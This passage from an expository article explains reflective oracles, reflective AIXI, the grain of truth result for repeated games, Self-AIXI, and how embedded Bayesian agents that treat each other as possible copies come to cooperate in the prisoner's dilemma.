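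The failure is a worst case, because a working Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in practice. They think normalisation is unlikely to help in environments that involve chance, but leave that question open too.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The best-known one determines whether a program will ever halt. It can't do this for programs that consult it, so deciding whether those programs halt requires a stronger oracle, and programs that consult the stronger oracle require one that is stronger still. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may call the same oracle and so avoid this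 hierarchy.

The programs can also toss coins. A question names a program T, an input and a number *p*, and asks, "Is the probability that T prints 1 on this input greater than *p*?" The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random, with any odds.

If T sometimes runs forever, its probabilities of printing 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The oracle then divides the remainder between the two outputs. Any division is allowed, as long as the oracle's answers are consistent with it for every *p*.

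Let T be a program designed to contradict the oracle. T obtains its own text by quining and asks the oracle whether its probability of printing 1 is greater than 1/2. T prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let *r* be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then T prints 1 with probability 1 − *r*.

- Suppose 1 − *r* is above 1/2. Then the oracle must answer yes, so *r* = 1 and T never prints 1, which is a contradiction.
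- Suppose 1 − *r* is below 1/2. Then the oracle must answer no, so *r* = 0 and T always prints 1, which is also a contradiction.
- So 1 − *r* is exactly 1/2, and *r* is 1/2 as well.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this question by tossing a fair coin. If T asked about 0.3 instead, the same argument shows that T would print 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle would answer yes 70% of the time. T's output is truly random because it depends on the coin toss. A logical inductor's price for a sentence about that price also settles near the threshold, but that sentence is already true or false.

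T can't avoid this by first finding its exact probability. A program can narrow down a probability to any precision by comparing it with 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, but it can never determine whether the probability equals a particular number.

The oracle also lets an agent choose its best action, which AIXI's computable hypotheses can't do. Suppose actions *a* and *b* have expected values V(*a*) and V(*b*) between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that prints 1 with probability (V(*a*) − V(*b*) + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes *a*. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then optimal. So an agent that considers environments with access to the oracle can itself be a program with that access.

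### Guesses that converge

The original proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point theorem and doesn't show how to find such an oracle. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses for each of the oracle's probabilities that converges to the right value. However, nothing indicates when the guesses are close.

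A simpler example is a program that guesses whether another program will halt. It watches the other program run and guesses "no" until it sees the program halt, then switches to "yes". The guess is always right eventually, but while it is still "no", there is no general way to tell whether it will change.

Exact AIXI is not limit-computable, although a version that only needs a nearly optimal action is. Reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, can be limit-computable, which means one can run an approximation of it, stop at any time and use the current guess. Wyeth and Hutter think researchers may have underrated reflective AIXI, given this advantage. The result depends on the choice of oracle, since some reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

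### A class that contains its own best responses

The class of all strategies that programs can follow with access to one fixed reflective oracle includes every computable strategy. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this class solves the grain of truth problem.

The strategy ζ covers the whole class. For every strategy in the class, there is a positive number *c* such that ζ gives any course of play at least *c* times the probability that the strategy gives it, so a player that uses ζ to predict its opponents has a grain of truth about whatever strategy in the class they follow. The program for ζ has to refer to its own probabilities, so it obtains its own text by Kleene's recursion theorem and queries the oracle about itself. Both ζ and the best response to it belong to the class, so players who all use ζ to predict one another give positive probability to what the others will do.

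By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, play in any repeated game with computable payoffs then comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the present round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. The randomness comes from the oracle, which can answer a player's question with a coin toss when the player has no reason to prefer either side.

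Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no rich class could do this. One of them, by the economist John Nachbar, applies only if, for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomising one chooses with more than some fixed probability. The oracle's class doesn't meet this condition. If we list all its programs as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, a strategy can ask the oracle in each round *t* what T_t would do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic program on the list disagrees with this strategy in at least one round.

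Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young showed that learning fails if someone adds a small random amount to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players don't randomise, and they can't all learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class excludes arbitrary real-valued payoffs, and that the oracle can produce exact ties through the way it divides up the missing probability of programs that run forever. This answers the objection, but it also shows how much the result depends on the oracle, since the players randomise correctly because the oracle can balance their options exactly.

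A harder case is a game whose rules the players don't know. A Bayesian player may then never learn enough, because it believes that exploring is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that some limit-computable strategies of this kind work in every computable game, meaning that for any ε, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response approaches 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

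### Self-AIXI

The same oracle helps an agent that is uncertain about its own policy. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about which policy it is following. It takes the action that would be best if it then behaved as it predicts it will, instead of planning far ahead. Over time it can learn that it improves on its predicted behaviour in this way at every step. It then takes those future improvements into account, so planning one step ahead can come to have the same effect as planning many steps ahead.

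This requires Self-AIXI's real policy to be among those it considers, which Catt and colleagues assumed without giving an example. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct one. The proof that Self-AIXI ends up acting like AIXI also requires, roughly, that unusual actions don't lead to situations where the agent's predicted behaviour is much further from optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that this condition fails for mixtures that weight programs by their simplicity.

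### Universes instead of environments

Self-AIXI models itself separately from the world, so learning about its own policy gives it no information about its surroundings. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have a single set of hypotheses, called universes. Each universe generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, as a hypothesis of Joint AIXI does. With a reflective oracle, the set can include universes that contain agents of this same kind.

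Such an agent updates its beliefs twice in every step, first on its own action and then on the percept that follows. The update on the action matters only if the agent's beliefs about its policy and its environment are coupled, meaning that their joint prior probability differs from the product of their separate priors. The paper measures the coupling by the logarithm of the ratio of the joint probability to that product. If a policy and an environment each have a prior probability of 0.5 but a joint probability of 0.4 instead of 0.25, the coupling is log₂ 1.6, or about 0.68 bits. The coupling lowers the upper limit on the agent's total prediction error in that universe by the same amount, but it doesn't necessarily lower the actual error.

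Coupled beliefs make sense if the environment contains similar agents. Several AI systems may come from the same base model, or agents may arrive separately at the same solution to a problem. An agent that knows this can use its own behaviour to predict what the others will do.

### How two copies learn to cooperate

The paper applies the idea to two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but don't know that they are identical. The payoffs follow Critch's version, with 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. Each agent cares only about the present round. It initially assigns probability α to the other player being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same prior.

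Let *p* be the agent's current probability that it faces a copy, and let *c* be the probability that an independent player would cooperate. A copy does whatever the agent does, so the expected payoffs are:

- for cooperating, 2*p* + 2(1 − *p*)*c*;
- for defecting, 1 + 2(1 − *p*)*c*.

The difference is 2*p* − 1, so the agent cooperates if *p* is above 1/2.

Suppose α is 0.2. Both agents defect at first, but each round in which their actions match is evidence that they are copies. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, *p* equals α/(α + (1 − α)*m*), where *m* is the prior probability that an independent player would have defected in all *k* rounds. The table uses made-up values of *m*.

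| Round | *m* | *p* | Action of both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

From then on, they always cooperate. But if the prior gives so much weight to policies that always defect that *m* never falls below 0.25, the agents never cooperate, even though they are still identical. The outcome therefore depends on the prior as well as on how similar the agents are.

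The paper argues that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a large α, because a universe with two copies of one agent takes about half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. It also proves that a prior based on program length always produces some coupling. An agent with a large α risks little in this game. If it cooperates in the first round and the other player defects, it gets 0 once, learns that the other player isn't a copy, and defects from then on.

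FairBots reach a similar result by reading each other's code and finding proofs, while the Bayesian agents need only a prior and a record of past moves.

### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each player could gain by defecting if the other still cooperated. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines an embedded equilibrium, which drops the assumption that the other player would still cooperate. All players share a probability distribution over the universes they might be in, and use it to predict the consequences of actions they never take.

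For two copies, this distribution might assign probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection, where ε shrinks to 0. An agent that considers defecting then concludes that the other would defect too, so it expects a payoff of 1 instead of 3. It does better by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium.

A subjective embedded equilibrium requires only that each agent respond to its own beliefs and that what actually happens not contradict them. The paper proves that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come close to such an equilibrium in repeated games where they know their payoffs and see all the moves. If they also share the same mixture of universes, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium. If their beliefs are not coupled, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result about Nash equilibria.

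When agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, subjective embedded equilibrium excludes very little, because any deterministic policies, however bad, form one under some beliefs. An agent may believe that any departure from its policy would be catastrophic. It then never departs from the policy and never discovers its mistake, much as the five-and-ten agent never finds out what the ten is worth. Ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. Having a grain of truth doesn't solve it, since that ensures accurate predictions only about what the agent actually does.

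### Choosing an action because it is good news

The copies cooperate because they follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. A causal version of the embedded agent would update its beliefs on percepts but not on its own actions, and two copies of it would defect.

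*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two reasons for the evidential choice. It makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and it fits current AI models, which predict what comes next from what came before and don't easily represent interventions. These are reasons to study such agents, but they don't show whether the agents are rational. A causal theorist can object that the other player's move doesn't depend on the agent's, so the agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other player does. An evidential theorist can reply that if the other player is a copy, the two can't choose differently, so the extra payoff is never available. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should hold the other's move fixed while it considers its own, even when it knows that the same program produces both.

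The paper also shows that an agent without coupled beliefs can cooperate because of a false belief. Suppose one of its hypotheses is an environment that copies its action, like the one that defeats Joint AIXI. After enough rounds in which the players' actions match, the agent cooperates because it believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. Nothing it observes will contradict this belief.

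Joint AIXI also reasons evidentially, because hypotheses that predicted its latest action gain weight before it predicts the percept. Wyeth and Hutter mention a compromise that uses the same hypotheses but weights them only by how well they predicted past percepts, given the actions. The compromise gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI or Joint AIXI does, up to a constant factor.

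### One oracle for all the players

The results about games require every player to use the same reflective oracle. Two oracles can differ in how they settle ties and in how they treat programs that run forever, so a strategy available with one may be unavailable with the other. A player with a different oracle from the rest therefore has no guarantee of a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify for separate agents. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

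The assumption is easier to defend for one agent that predicts itself, because it can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about its environment. Those predictions can converge even if the environment doesn't consult an oracle.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a different oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about the weighted average of the predictions of all programs that consult the same oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't give arbitrary outputs the probability that is missing when programs run forever. But all agents that use it must have the same prior, which a reflective oracle doesn't require. Each agent can also ask it only a limited number of questions per action, which rules out planning over an infinite future.

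### Unlimited computation

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI's unbounded computation a serious limitation. For example, it isn't clear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve its own program, since a faster program is of no use to an agent with unlimited time to think. Limit-computability doesn't help much, because an agent that has to act by noon can use whatever guess it has by then but can't know how good that guess is.

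These agents therefore have only some of the features Demski and Garrabrant attribute to an embedded agent. They can reason about themselves and about others like them, but they are not smaller than the worlds they consider. The convergence theorems also assume that the agent's policy keeps running as designed, whatever happens in the environment. Space-time embedded intelligence drops that assumption by having the environment carry out the agent's computations. Wyeth and Hutter doubt, however, that this framework assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

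People who try to outguess each other also face a regress, but they stop after a few steps because their time and memory are limited. Wyeth and colleagues suggest a reflective oracle as one possible model of how such reasoning ends.
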